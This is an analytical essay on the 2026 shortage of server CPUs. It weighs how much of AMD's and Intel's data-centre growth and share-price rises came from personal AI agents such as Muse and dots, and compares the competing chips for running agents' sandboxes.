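Intel's forecast is lower mostly because of PCs. Martin (2026) reports in *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand* that Intel expects PC chip sales to fall 20% from the third quarter to the fourth. That would reduce them by about $1.6 billion from the third quarter's $8.1 billion. The midpoint of Intel's total revenue forecast is only $1.0 billion below its third-quarter revenue, so its other businesses, including the data centre, could grow by a combined $0.6 billion or so.

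Intel's shares nevertheless fell more than 30% the day after the results, according to *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth* (Wheatley, 2026). Investors were reacting to the weak forecast and to doubts about whether Intel could meet demand. The fall was therefore a misleading sign of CPU demand, which was rising.

### CPUs and GPUs in AMD's figures

AMD reports its EPYC CPUs and Instinct GPUs in the same data-centre segment, but its executives' remarks give a rough idea of the split. In November, AMD said its data-centre AI business, which sells the GPUs, would overtake server CPUs in the fourth quarter. Server CPUs must therefore have made up at least half of the segment in the third quarter, or about $4.3 billion.

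AMD's server CPU sales were also growing faster than its GPU sales at that point. Kovar reports that server sales to cloud companies and to other businesses both more than doubled, when AMD had forecast growth of more than 80%. The segment that includes both CPUs and GPUs grew 97%, so the rest of the segment must have grown by less than that.

If AMD's data-centre revenue reaches $12.2 billion in the fourth quarter and AI chips make up more than half of it, those chips will bring in at least $6.1 billion, compared with at most $4.3 billion in the third quarter. At least half of the $3.6 billion increase in data-centre revenue would then come from GPUs and the racks built around them. AMD's total revenue would also pass Intel's for the first time, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD expects to outsell Intel in Q4 for the first time*, but that would be little evidence of demand for CPUs.

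AMD expects its server revenue to double in 2027. Three months earlier, it had forecast growth of more than 70%. Su attributed the change to customers expanding their plans and AMD securing more supply. The new forecast therefore reflects both demand and how many chips AMD can get.

On the November call, Su also cited Muse and dots as examples of how fast personal agents were growing, and said more than ten million people had activated a Muse agent in its first six weeks. She said cloud companies had added "significant EPYC capacity" for personal and business agents, but gave no figure in her prepared remarks. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, had made the general argument about agents that spring in the company's first-quarter release (Intel, 2026).

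### Market share

AMD's faster growth could mean that customers are switching from Intel rather than buying more CPUs, and some are switching. AMD outpaced Intel in the first quarter of 2026, according to a May analysis from the market research firm Counterpoint, *Agentic AI-Driven CPU Renaissance Helps AMD Outpace Intel in Q1 2026* (Shah, 2026). By July, AMD put its share of data-centre CPU revenue at 46%, Digital Citizen reported, and AMD says it gained more share in the third quarter.

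The third-quarter results are consistent with that figure. If AMD sold at least $4.3 billion of server CPUs and Intel at most $7.3 billion, AMD had at least 37% of their combined sales. The true share is probably higher, because Intel's data-centre segment includes some products that aren't CPUs.

But customers switching between the two companies can't explain why both grew this much in the same quarter. Their combined sales were about $11.6 billion on the same figures. AMD's estimate for the whole server CPU market in 2025 was $26 billion, an average of $6.5 billion a quarter.

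### More chips or higher prices?

Revenue can rise because a company sells more chips or gets more money for each one. Intel's revenue would rise 78% if prices and volumes each went up by about a third, since 1.33 × 1.33 is about 1.78. If higher prices still accounted for most of Intel's growth in the third quarter, as FactSet found in August, Intel sold at most a third more chips than a year earlier.

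The average price can also rise because customers choose chips with more cores, which give them more computing capacity, unlike a price increase on the same chip.

Profit margins are consistent with higher prices but don't prove that prices rose. Intel's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 38.2% to 43% in a year, but better factory output would also have raised it. AMD's margin, excluding some accounting items, rose by only 1.9 percentage points to 56%, although its product mix changed and some components became more expensive.

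Higher prices are still useful evidence of a shortage. Customers can cancel orders, but those who pay a third more for a chip show that they want it at that price.

### How the shortage developed

In October 2025, almost a year before Muse came out, Intel forecast that demand would exceed supply into 2026. Its data-centre revenue was still slipping at the time.

Tom's Hardware reports that Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, told a Morgan Stanley conference in March 2026 that some customers were looking at long-term agreements to secure their supply. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said at the same event that CPU demand had "far exceeded my expectations". Both companies were already reporting shortages of server CPUs in China.

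*Server CPUs are AI boom's next scarce commodity* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Chinese cloud and internet companies were coming under pressure in July to sign long-term supply commitments. Sellers could previously get such terms only for the scarcest components. Signing means giving up the chance to wait for lower prices or switch suppliers, which few buyers would do if CPUs were easy to find.

Tan said on Intel's second-quarter call that demand "continues to outpace our growing supply" (Kovar, 2026, *Intel CEO*). Intel sold $20 billion of new shares in August and is using the money to expand production. In September, Tan said Intel could supply only about half of what the companies building frontier AI models wanted. This estimate is more specific than most remarks about the shortage, but it covers only one group of customers, who may have wanted more than they would have bought.

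An explosion at an Intel factory in Israel in October killed two workers and shut the plant. At the end of the month, Tan told analysts he was "disappointed" that Intel hadn't met demand in the third quarter. Intel estimated that the shutdown would reduce fourth-quarter revenue by $300 million and warned of a similar loss in the first quarter of 2027, according to 凤凰网's *英特尔盘后暴跌21%* (2026). Intel's server CPUs were therefore likely to stay scarce into the new year.

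AMD's position in November was better, though accounts of it differ. Wheatley writes that AMD had no such problems because it had secured the parts for its planned growth, while 东方财富网 reports that AMD's managers acknowledged that demand exceeded supply. Both can be true, since a company can have enough parts to double its sales and still have to turn some orders away. Kovar reports that when an analyst asked whether demand would exceed supply if AMD could get more components, Su talked about customers' schedules and AMD's work with suppliers.

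### What limits supply

A blank silicon wafer takes about three months to become finished chips. A chipmaker that gets an unexpected order in September can fill it from stock or with chips meant for another customer, but wafers started that day won't be ready until December. Building a new factory takes much longer.

Intel makes most of its server CPUs itself, and Tan listed three problems in October:

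- **Yield and speed on Intel 3,** one of its newer manufacturing processes. Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. If it rose from 60% to 75% (illustrative figures), Intel would get 25% more chips from the same wafers.
- **A shortage of substrates across the industry.** A substrate is the layer underneath a chip that connects it to the circuit board. Intel's recent Xeons combine several pieces of silicon in one package and need an advanced kind. Finished silicon has to wait if there is no substrate for it.
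- **The shutdown in Israel,** which affects server CPUs made on an older process. Wafers that are in the machines when the power fails are usually scrap, so output stays low for months after the factory reopens.

The accident explains only a small part of the shortage. A loss of $300 million is about 4% of Intel's third-quarter data-centre revenue, and Tan had said in September, before the explosion, that Intel could meet only half of one important group's demand.

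Intel expects to spend about $20 billion on plants and equipment in 2026 and considerably more in 2027. Better yields could increase supply within months, but most of the new equipment will take longer to do so. The spending suggests that Intel believes the demand will last, although the company also needs factory capacity for its contract manufacturing business.

AMD has no factories, so it competes with TSMC's other customers for wafers and packaging. Its GPUs also need some of the same capacity as its CPUs. Su travelled to Taiwan in October to meet TSMC and other suppliers, and AMD plans to increase its supply substantially in 2027. Depending on which parts are scarce, increasing GPU production faster could leave less for CPUs, or increasing CPU production faster could leave less for GPUs.

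AMD can't finish a GPU without high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor in the same package. A server CPU uses separate memory modules, so AMD can ship the CPU without them, but the customer can't use it until they arrive. Machines like Muse's need a lot of memory for each thread, so a memory shortage could delay them even when there are enough CPUs.

The memory shortage has also hurt PC sales by making computers more expensive. Intel expects the PC market to shrink by 12% in 2026 and perhaps another 10% in 2027. This could free some production for servers, because AMD and Intel use related designs in both markets. The gain is likely to be modest at Intel, since a production line idled by weak PC demand can't necessarily make the Xeons customers want.

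### When buyers order twice

Suppose an AI company needs 100,000 server CPUs and doubts that either AMD or Intel can deliver that many. It orders 100,000 from each and plans to cancel whatever it doesn't need. Each chipmaker delivers 50,000. The company now has all the CPUs it needs, but each chipmaker can truthfully say that it filled only half of the company's order. Together, their order books still show orders for another 100,000 CPUs, all of which the company will cancel.

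Tan's statement about supplying half of demand would be accurate both in this case and if the frontier-model companies needed twice as many chips as they could get from anyone.

Buyers can inflate their orders with a single supplier too. If Intel gives every customer half of what it orders, a customer that needs 100,000 chips can get them by ordering 200,000. Once all customers do this, Intel can fill only a quarter of each order, which gives customers a reason to order even more the next time. Intel can also receive duplicate orders by accident, when a customer asks two server makers for the same machines and each orders the processors.

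Agents' software runs on both AMD and Intel chips, which makes double ordering easier. Double ordering still adds some cost, because the two companies' processors need different circuit boards and a customer has to test its systems on both. The extra cost is small for large cloud companies because they already use both.

A little evidence suggests that some buyers are taking more chips than they immediately need. An executive at a company that builds Intel-based systems told Martin that he hadn't seen the shortages Intel describes. He suspected that server makers such as Dell had enough chips set aside for ordinary businesses, while the largest cloud companies were asking for everything Intel had. The cloud companies could be hoarding chips, or they could really be short of them. This is also the view of only one anonymous executive, who doesn't serve the customers he was describing.

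Other evidence suggests that most of the chips are going to use:

- AMD says that cloud companies installed large numbers of EPYC servers in the third quarter, both for their own services and to rent out.
- Sales of EPYC servers to their final business customers reached a record. If server makers had only been stockpiling chips, AMD's sales to them would have risen without a matching rise in their own sales.
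- AMD discusses installation schedules with its customers, which should expose some orders for chips that have nowhere to go.

All of this comes from AMD. Su was talking about GPUs when she said that AMD knew which data centres its chips were going to. GPUs go into large projects with dedicated power and cooling, which are hard to fake. CPUs fit into far more places, so AMD would find it harder to notice a customer ordering too many.

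According to Kovar, manufacturers have committed to more than 240 server designs for AMD's Venice chips, a 20% increase over the previous generation. 东方财富网's summary describes this as an increase in orders, but a manufacturer can offer a new design before any customer has ordered it.

AMD's own inventory has grown to $11.5 billion, nearly twice the cost of the goods it sold in the third quarter. AMD says it is preparing for higher data-centre sales, which fits its fourth-quarter forecast. Some of the inventory must be for GPUs. If customers had placed duplicate orders and began to cancel them, AMD would be left with much of this inventory.

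Long-term contracts can discourage double ordering, depending on their terms. A customer that has to pay for 100,000 chips whether or not it takes them is unlikely to sign the same contract with both AMD and Intel. But if the customer can reserve chips and cancel cheaply, signing with both is a sensible precaution, and adding up the contracts would then count some demand twice.

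## How much of the rise is due to Muse and dots?

Muse and dots probably account for only a small part of the rise in CPU sales so far. Muse's four million weekly users could be responsible for about 8% of the increase in AMD's and Intel's third-quarter sales if Meta kept all their machines running constantly, but for less than 1% if it switched idle machines off. Dots came out in the last days of September, too late to affect that quarter. The two products seem to have had more effect on investors' expectations of future sales.

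### The rally of 21 September

On Monday 21 September, 13 days after Muse came out, AMD's shares rose about 10% and its market value passed $1 trillion for the first time. Intel rose 12.2% and Arm 17%. *Nasdaq Jumps 599 Points to Hit a New High* (Venema, 2026) credited all three gains to optimism about Muse. *AMD reaches a $1 trillion market cap as chip stocks drive rally* (Ruberry, 2026) also linked AMD's milestone to Muse, which had just topped Apple's chart of free downloads.

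Reuters, a much larger news organization, confirmed the gains but explained them differently. Its closing report, The Straits Times' *Nasdaq notches record-high close, AI optimism reignites and US Treasury yields retreat* (2026), lists several causes:

- Oil prices fell to an 11-day low on hopes for talks between the United States and Iran.
- The yield on ten-year US government bonds fell below 5%, which makes companies' future profits worth more today.
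- Investors saw signs that AI spending was still growing, a week after safety warnings from the leaders of AI companies had set off a fall in technology shares.

The report mentions Muse only as a reason for Meta's own 11.4% rise. A second Reuters article, *AMD joins $1 trillion club as chipmakers rally on AI-driven demand* (carried by KSL), quotes an investor who said money was "moving back into the AI trade". The article credits AMD's gains in market share to demand for CPUs that work alongside GPUs in inference servers. Chatbots as well as agents need these host CPUs.

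Oil prices and bond yields affect most shares, so they can't easily explain why CPU companies rose so much more than other chipmakers. But these three companies' shares tend to swing more than the average chip share. On 17 September, they rose about two to two and a half times as much as the main index of US chip shares, according to 界面新闻's *美股收盘：纳指、标普500指数涨超1%* (2026). The table shows how much they would have risen on 21 September at the same multiples.

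| | Chip index | AMD | Intel | Arm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rise on 17 September | 3.1% | Over 6% | Over 7% | Over 8% |
| Rise on 21 September at the same multiples | 4.3% | About 8% | About 10% | About 11% |
| Actual rise on 21 September | 4.3% | About 10% | 12.2% | 17% |

The general rise in chip shares therefore doesn't explain roughly two percentage points of AMD's rise, three of Intel's and six of Arm's. Muse is a plausible reason for some of this. But one earlier day is a weak basis for comparison, and enthusiasm for Muse may also have lifted the shares on 17 September.

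### What the October reports added

By October, analysts were crediting OpenAI's agents too. According to research that CFi.CN summarized on 9 October, Muse and dots were pushing the market towards one cloud computer per person. That is a forecast of how people will use agents, and its accuracy doesn't depend on what AMD and Intel had sold by then.

Independent analysts quoted in *AMD unveils Helion as agentic AI fuels demand for data center CPUs* (Thomas, 2026) were more cautious. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said that agents "could" increase demand for CPUs, and that the industry expected the number of AI chips per CPU to fall from 16 to 4 and eventually to 1. Kanishka Chauhan of Gartner said that CPUs already did much of the work of coordinating AI models, so AMD's new rack design reflected an existing division of labour. These are opinions about agents in general, and the expected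 ratio does not show what Meta or OpenAI bought.

Later in the month, Moadel (2026) reported in *Intel Rises 5% as New Street Upgrade Cites Server CPU Shortage* that a New Street analyst had recommended buying Intel because the shortage could last for years. That shortage had begun long before either agent came out. AMD's Lisa Su, the best-informed person to name both products, did so in November but didn't say how many processors their agents used.

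### Growth before Muse

AMD's data-centre revenue had more than doubled by the second quarter of 2026, and Intel had warned of a shortage in October 2025. Executives were already crediting agents for the demand. *AMD CFO Says Agentic AI Is Driving 'Tremendous' CPU Demand* (Rautmare, 2026) reported in early June that AMD expected its CPU revenue to grow 70% in the second quarter. According to The Next Web's *AMD’s CTO*, AMD's technology chief, Mark Papermaster, cited an estimate in July that today's agents need roughly four times as much CPU work.

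Share prices were also rising before Muse launched. By the beginning of May, AMD was up about 66% for the year (BNN Bloomberg, *AMD forecast sparks AI-driven rally in US chipmaker stocks*, 2026). In June, a Bank of America forecast of a $170 billion server CPU market sent Intel up 8% and AMD up 4% in early trading (Moadel, *Intel Jumps 8%, AMD Rises 4%*, 2026). The June reaction came three months before Muse existed and was much the same as the one in September.

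KSL's figures imply that AMD's shares started the year at about $215 and reached $613 on 21 September. The shares were already above $500 in July, so at least 70% of the year's rise came before Muse. About 13% of the rise came on 21 September.

Muse's popularity can't have had much effect on the third-quarter results either. Muse came out about three weeks before the quarter ended, so even if it drew more users than Meta expected and Meta ordered more processors, AMD couldn't have made them in time.

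### Could Meta and OpenAI have ordered early?

Large companies order hardware long before they launch a product. In October, OpenAI (2025) announced that it would install six gigawatts of AMD GPUs, starting with the first gigawatt in the second half of 2026, at least nine months later. If Meta planned Muse on a similar schedule, it would have ordered the processors around the end of 2025, and they would appear in AMD's sales for the first half of 2026.

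This could well be true of some orders. But a gigawatt of GPUs needs new buildings and power supplies, while CPUs for agents can go into data centres that already exist, so Meta may not have needed to order the CPUs that early. An order at the end of 2025 would also have been too late to cause the shortage Intel described that October.

Public statements from OpenAI and Meta don't show how much of the rise is due to Muse and dots. OpenAI's announcement is about GPUs, and Meta's launch post doesn't name a processor. Many of Meta's millions of installed EPYCs must have been running Facebook and Instagram before anyone planned Muse, yet CFi.CN treats them, along with Meta's contract for Amazon's Graviton chips, as proof that the expansion is under way.

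Even Meta might find it hard to say which processors it bought for Muse, because it can run the agents on servers it already has and buy new ones for the work the agents displace. The demand due to Muse is the number of processors Meta would not otherwise have bought, and a record of which chips the agents run on doesn't show that number.

### How large could the effect be?

AMD's server CPU sales more than doubled to at least $4.3 billion in the third quarter, an increase of at least $2.1 billion from a year earlier. Intel's data-centre revenue rose by $3.2 billion. The table compares several possible causes with the combined increase of about $5.3 billion. For Muse, it multiplies the earlier estimates of how many processors four million users need by $13,500, about the list price of a flagship chip.

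| Possible cause | Calculation | Amount | Share of the increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Muse, with machines on only while working | 2,300 processors | $31 million | 0.6% |
| Muse, with every machine always on | 31,250 processors | $420 million | 8% |
| Everything Meta buys from AMD | 5.5% of AMD's revenue | $740 million | 14% |
| Ordinary growth in server sales | 9% of sales a year earlier | $560 million | 11% |
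| Higher prices at Intel | A third more for the same number of chips | $1.4 billion | 26% |

The Muse estimates are probably too high, because Meta pays less than list price and the estimates assume it bought every processor in a single quarter. They would be too low if Meta had bought processors in advance for many more users than it has.

Meta reportedly accounts for about 5.5% of AMD's revenue, which limits how many CPUs it could have bought in advance. That share includes GPUs, as well as CPUs for all of Meta's other services. Even if Meta had bought nothing from AMD a year earlier and now bought only for Muse, its purchases would make up about a seventh of the combined increase. The 5.5% is an estimate, and Meta's share may have grown since. No similar limit applies to OpenAI, because it may rent CPUs from cloud companies, and AMD would count the chips as sales to those companies.

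The machines Roach and Downing described are some evidence of a link with AMD, but the chip used for dots is from an older generation, so OpenAI or its supplier may have had it long before dots came out.

Intel's 78% rise in data-centre revenue is harder to connect to either product, because nobody has shown that Muse or dots run on its chips. Agents could have helped Intel indirectly if Meta took AMD chips that other customers wanted and those customers bought from Intel instead. But that effect can't be much larger than the number of chips Meta took, which the table suggests was small.

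Intel's shares nevertheless rose more than AMD's on 21 September. Investors may have expected a general rise in CPU demand, which would matter more to Intel because AMD also depends on GPUs. They also couldn't have known what Roach found, since his article came out four days later. On 30 September, the day after dots launched, Intel was up 3% at midday while AMD slipped, according to *Intel Rises 3% as Chip Contender Caps Off Surprisingly Strong September* (Moadel, 2026).

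### Other sources of CPU demand

Coding agents are probably a larger source of demand than personal agents, or soon will be. The GitHub Copilot study covered 13.5 million sessions in one week, many of them on developers' own computers. Assuming each session lasted an hour, moving them all to the cloud would keep about 80,000 machines running on average. That is close to the 97,000 Muse would need if all its users used their full free allowance, and Copilot is only one coding tool.

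This move to the cloud was already under way. Huxiu writes that every new product from OpenAI and Anthropic since June has run in the cloud by default. In July, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Work, which gives each user a cloud workspace, and on 10 September it began offering developers sandboxes through its Agents API. Grok Bot and Instinct, two other personal agents, also have persistent cloud computers. Investors may therefore be wrong to credit Muse in particular, even if cloud agents are raising CPU demand.

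Intel has its own agent customers. Its shares rose nearly 4% on 24 September, to their highest close since July, after it announced work with Alibaba's cloud business on lightweight browsers for very large numbers of agents (每日经济新闻, *美股三大指数收盘涨跌不一*, 2026).

Training may also explain part of the shortage, as Burke argues, but there are few figures. According to Futurum Group's *AMD Advancing AI 2026*, the computation used to train the most advanced models grows about fivefold a year. If a company's training sandboxes grew at the same rate, from 200,000 running at once to a million, the extra 800,000 would need 6,250 of the chips that Muse runs on, assuming two threads each and no sharing. That is nearly three times as many as Muse needs if its machines are on only while working. Several companies train models this way.

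Ordinary servers are the easiest source to estimate because they have a long sales history. At the high single-digit growth that FactSet describes, they account for about a tenth of the third-quarter increase. Companies may be replacing old servers faster than usual, which would raise that share. But a company doesn't always need as many new chips as it had old ones. AMD (2026) estimates that its new Venice processors do 1.8 times as much work as Turin on a standard test, so a company could replace 180 Turins with 100 Venices.

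Neither AMD nor Intel reports host CPU sales separately in its quarterly results, which is the largest gap in the evidence. Futurum Group notes that AMD does forecast host CPUs separately from CPUs for agents' sandboxes. If AMD also reported actual sales this way, it would be much easier to tell how much of the growth comes from agents.

### What a rise in share prices can show

When someone buys an AMD share, the money goes to the seller, not to AMD, and the purchase doesn't involve an order for processors. The share price rises because buyers now expect higher profits or are willing to pay more for the same expected profits.

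The gain on 21 September added about $90 billion to AMD's value. Ten million Muse machines running constantly would need 78,125 processors, worth about $1.1 billion at list price. Sales of that size can't justify a $90 billion gain. Investors may have taken Muse's popularity as a sign that hundreds of millions of people will use such agents for many years, in which case a 10% rise could be reasonable.

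AMD's share price rose by about 70% between May and 21 September, and almost all of that rise matched higher profit forecasts. In May, the shares cost about 40 times the profit per share that analysts expected over the coming year, and on 21 September they cost about 41 times. Most of the one-day jump, however, probably came from investors paying more for the same forecast, about 41 times expected profit instead of 37, because analysts rarely revise their forecasts within hours.

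The gains didn't last. Arm's shares fell nearly 8% on 24 September, 每日经济新闻 reported. Intel's shares fell more than 30% in a day after its October results. AMD closed at $530.14 on 18 November, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Shares Gain 5.3% as OpenAI Reports Chip-Design Improvements* (2026). That was about 5% below its price just before the September rally, although AMD had reported record data-centre revenue two weeks earlier.

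## Will the orders go to AMD and Intel or to other chipmakers?

AMD will probably get a large share of the orders for personal agents' machines, and Intel a smaller one. AMD has confirmed that its chips run Muse, and OpenAI chose AMD's CPUs to work alongside its own AI chip. But Meta has also agreed to use Arm CPUs from three suppliers, and the Amazon contract alone covers enough cores for about ten million Muse machines.

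### Meta's contracts

Meta has announced agreements with four suppliers of server CPUs in 2026.

| Announced | Supplier | CPUs | Stated purpose | Are agents mentioned? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2026 | Nvidia | Grace without GPUs, with Vera on trial | More work per watt | In general, for Vera |
| February | AMD | Venice, then its successor Verano | AI infrastructure | No |
| March | Arm | Arm AGI CPU and later generations | AI and general computing | In general, by Arm |
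| April | Amazon | Tens of millions of Graviton cores | CPU-heavy work behind agents | In general |

The February agreement is mainly about GPUs. AMD will supply up to six gigawatts of them, and Meta can earn up to 160 million AMD shares as the GPU shipments reach certain milestones (AMD, 2026). CPU purchases don't count towards those milestones, but AMD's Helios rack combines 72 GPUs with 18 Venice host CPUs, according to TBR's *AMD Enters the Execution Phase of its Full-stack AI Strategy*. At 2,000 watts per GPU, the round figure used earlier, one gigawatt would include about 125,000 host CPUs. Ten million Muse machines would need only about 39,000 Venice chips, so AMD could sell Meta more CPUs with its GPUs than for Muse.

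Of the contracts, Amazon's most resembles an advance purchase for agents. In April, five months before Muse came out, Meta (2026) said that its work on agents required more CPUs. The companies say the deal covers tens of millions of cores, though Quartz (2026) calls them "processors". A Graviton5 chip has 192 cores, so 20 million cores would be about 104,000 processors. Each core runs one thread, and a Muse machine has two vCPUs, so those cores could run ten million machines without sharing cores between them.

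It isn't clear that Meta will run Muse on Amazon's Graviton chips. Amazon's *Meta signs agreement with AWS to power agentic AI* says that Meta can run its own virtual machines on the chips, which Muse would need, but it also lists code generation, search and training frontier models as uses. Amazon hosts the processors, according to TechRadar's *Tens of millions of Graviton cores*, and Meta may prefer to keep its users' emails and passwords in its own data centres. Amazon would also be renting out machines to run an agent that it has blocked from its shop.

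Meta plans to use the Arm chip for more than agents. Meta (2026) says it will use the chip for its family of apps and alongside MTIA, its own AI chip. That description fits both host CPUs and ordinary web servers. Arm emphasizes agents much more in its announcement, as a company selling a new chip to many customers would.

Nvidia normally sells its Grace CPU on a board with GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Meta will deploy standalone Nvidia Grace CPUs in production* describes Meta's deployment as the first large one to use Grace alone. Converge Digest's *Meta and NVIDIA deepen co-design across CPUs, GPUs and AI networking* interprets the deployment as replacing some x86 servers. Nvidia lists Meta among the companies working to deploy its Vera CPU, and says Vera suits services such as consumer agents.

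AMD came closest to describing Muse before its launch. A July announcement, published in Chinese as 台灣產經新聞網's *從EPYC到Helios，AMD與Meta攜手擴展AI的未來* (2026), said CPUs were increasingly coordinating agents and running their tools and code. Meta was then testing Venice servers in its labs.

In October AMD said that its EPYC chips run the dedicated computing environments behind Muse, as 杨 (2026) reported in *AMD 宣布向 Meta 投资 10 亿美元深化 AI 基础设施合作*. This confirms what users had found by running commands inside their machines, but 杨 doesn't give the number of chips. AMD was announcing a $1 billion investment in Meta's sale of new shares, not an order from Meta, as Lilly (2026) also reported in *AMD Bets $1 Billion On Meta*. Nvidia had already put in $3 billion. If Meta accounts for about 5.5% of AMD's revenue, $1 billion is roughly what Meta spends with AMD in four months. A supplier that invests in its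 customer is partly financing its own sales, so the investment is poor evidence of how many CPUs Meta needs.

### OpenAI's choice of a host CPU

OpenAI has designed an AI chip called Jalapeño with the chip company Broadcom. It handles only inference for language models, and each server also needs a host CPU. Three days after dots came out, Roach (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Jalapeño ASICs are deployed alongside AMD EPYC ‘Turin’ CPUs as hosts* that OpenAI uses AMD's Turin for this.

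Richard Ho, OpenAI's vice-president for hardware, called the choice of AMD's Turin "pragmatic". According to IT之家's *OpenAI自研Jalapeño ASIC量产部署，因“务实”选择AMD Turin主机* (2026), Ho said Turin was fast enough for everything the project needed, and OpenAI's partners already knew how to build servers around it. He also said OpenAI wanted to limit risk and deploy its Jalapeño chip quickly. He considered Nvidia's Vera, sold on its own, "a little bit behind" in maturity.

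This is good evidence that familiarity helps AMD, since OpenAI was free to pick any CPU, but it is weaker evidence about agents' machines. Jalapeño's software keeps the entire inference loop on the chip to minimize the host CPU's role, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*. In August, OpenAI also expected to have only a limited number of Jalapeño systems in place by the end of the year, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026).

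OpenAI hasn't committed to x86. Arm (2026) names OpenAI as one of eight further customers for the AGI CPU. The uses Arm lists for these customers include managing AI chips and hosting tasks and applications. Hosting could include machines for agents, but Arm doesn't say which customer plans which use. The only known link between dots and a particular CPU is still the older EPYC chip that appeared in benchmark results.

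### What an agent's computer needs from a processor

The number of threads on a chip determines how many agents can compute at the same moment. A single agent seldom needs many threads, so an operator will usually do better to share a chip's cores among many agents.

Fast threads speed up work that can't be divided among cores. A browser, for example, runs most of a page's scripts one after another on a single thread, so spare cores don't help. But Adiletta and colleagues found that an agent's tools spend much of their time waiting, which limits the benefit of faster threads.

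Memory capacity is how much data a machine can hold, and bandwidth is how fast the processor can read it. Chipmakers often advertise bandwidth per core. Vera has 1.2 terabytes a second for 88 cores, or 13.6 gigabytes a second per core, and Arm promises 6 gigabytes a second per core for its chip. High bandwidth helps a program that works through a lot of data, but a browser that sits open overnight needs capacity instead. Muse's 8 GB for two vCPUs works out to 4 GB per vCPU.

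A chip that uses less power saves little on electricity. Intel's densest rack, described below, draws 133.45 kilowatts and has enough cores for about 23,000 Muse machines with two cores each. Each machine therefore draws 5.8 watts, or about 4.2 kilowatt-hours a month. At an illustrative 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs 34 cents, compared with about $6.50 for the hardware in the earlier estimate. Halving the power would save 17 cents a month per machine.

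When a data centre can't draw any more power, the power saved can be worth more than that. Ten million such machines would use 58 megawatts, and halving this would free 29 megawatts, enough for about 14,500 GPUs at 2,000 watts each.

The agents' software also has to run on the chips Meta chooses. Linux and the browser run on Arm, and Meta can prepare an Arm version of its own software once for all users. It has less control over what the agents install later. For example, a user might ask an agent to convert some old files, and the only program that can read them might come compiled for x86. An agent on an Arm machine would have to find the source code and compile it for Arm, or run the program through an emulator, which is slower because it has to translate the instructions.

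Meta can't resume a suspended x86 machine on an Arm server, because the machine's saved memory contains x86 instructions. It could instead start a fresh Arm machine and attach the user's files, much as it already does when it updates the system. Documents would survive the move, but any x86 programs the agent had installed would stop working.

### The competing chips

Intel's entry is a rack with more than 46,000 Xeon 6+ cores, according to *6 Big Intel, AMD And Nvidia AI Data Center Announcements*, Martin's (2026) report from an industry conference in October. The chips have up to 288 efficiency cores, which are small and use less power but run more slowly. Nvidia says one rack of Vera chips can run more than 22,500 sandboxes at once, according to daily.dev's *NVIDIA Vera CPU delivers high performance bandwidth and efficiency for AI factories*. That is almost exactly one sandbox per core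 across 256 chips.

The table shows how many Muse machines each company's densest rack could run, with one column for two threads per machine and the other for two whole cores. Machines don't share threads or cores.

| Chip | Cores | Threads | Cores per rack | Machines at two threads | Machines at two cores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AMD Turin (x86) | 128 in Muse's servers | 256 | 27,000 with larger chips | 27,000 | 13,500 |
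| AMD Venice (x86) | 256 | 512 | 32,768 | 32,768 | 16,384 |
| Intel Xeon 6+ (x86) | 288 | 288 | 46,000 | 23,000 | 23,000 |
| Nvidia Vera (Arm) | 88 | 176 | 22,500 | 22,500 | 11,250 |
| Arm AGI CPU (Arm) | 136 | 136 | 45,000 | 22,500 | 22,500 |

Venice ranks first by thread count and Xeon 6+ by core count, but neither count is entirely fair. Two threads sharing a Venice core do much less than two Venice cores would, and an Intel efficiency core probably does less than a Venice core running one thread.

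Memory may cancel out the difference between the two racks in the table. With one 64 GB module per channel, as in the earlier estimate, AMD's rack of 128 Venice chips has room for 16,384 Muse machines. Intel's rack, with about 160 chips and 12 channels per chip, has room for 15,360. The two racks would run almost the same number of agents unless the buyer paid for larger modules.

The figures for power are less complete. Intel rates its 288-core x86 chip at 450 watts, or 1.6 watts per core, and Arm rates its 136-core chip at 300 watts, or 2.2 watts per core. x86 chips therefore don't always use more power per core, contrary to a common assumption. Arm's cores are probably faster, though, so its chip could still do more work per watt.

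### Why the vendors' benchmarks disagree

Each seller has a number that puts its own chip ahead:

- Nvidia claims up to 1.5 times the performance of competing x86 chips in agents' sandboxes.
- AMD's *AAI 2026* claims that Venice runs the most agents per watt, per dollar and per rack.
- Arm claims more than twice the performance per rack of x86, and marks this as an estimate.

Nvidia's and AMD's claims can both be true. Suppose a job keeps one core busy for 15 seconds on Venice and 10 seconds on Vera. This takes Nvidia's figure at its most favourable and assumes it refers to the speed of each sandbox. A Venice core then finishes four jobs a minute and a Vera core six.

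| | Vera | Venice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time for one job | 10 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Jobs per minute, one chip | 528 | 1,024 |
| Jobs per minute, one rack | About 135,000 | About 131,000 |

Vera finishes a single job clearly faster than Venice, but a Venice chip has almost twice the output of a Vera chip, and the racks are nearly equal in output. Using the second thread on each core could put either rack ahead. The time for a single job matters to someone waiting for an agent. Meta's costs depend more on the output of each chip and rack, and on the price of each chip, which the benchmarks leave out.

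The comparisons may also be out of date. Arm published its estimate in March, before AMD launched Venice and Intel launched Xeon 6+. Arm's rack holds about as many cores as Intel's now does. Nvidia seems to have made its comparison before the summer too, since it described Vera systems as due in the second half of the year. A useful test would run the same errands on all of these chips, with the same amount of memory per agent, and report the time, power and cost. An outside laboratory would have to run it, because each company has a reason to choose errands that suit its own chip.

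### Helion and the cost of separation

In October AMD introduced Helion, a design for racks in which CPUs run the agents and GPUs elsewhere run the models. The name is easily confused with Helios, the rack full of GPUs. Thomas describes several versions. The largest cloud companies can have CPU-only racks, which hold the 32,768 Venice cores in the table above. Ordinary businesses can have one rack with both CPU and GPU servers, with up to 16 GPUs. A router in the rack sends each request to a suitable model, which may be an open-source one on the rack's own GPUs or a stronger one in the cloud. AMD expected the first racks from its partners in November.

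The main advantage is that a company can buy CPUs and GPUs in whatever proportion it needs. If its agents start compiling more code, it can add CPUs without buying GPUs that it would not use. The GPUs can also serve requests from many racks that run agents, so they are less likely to sit idle.

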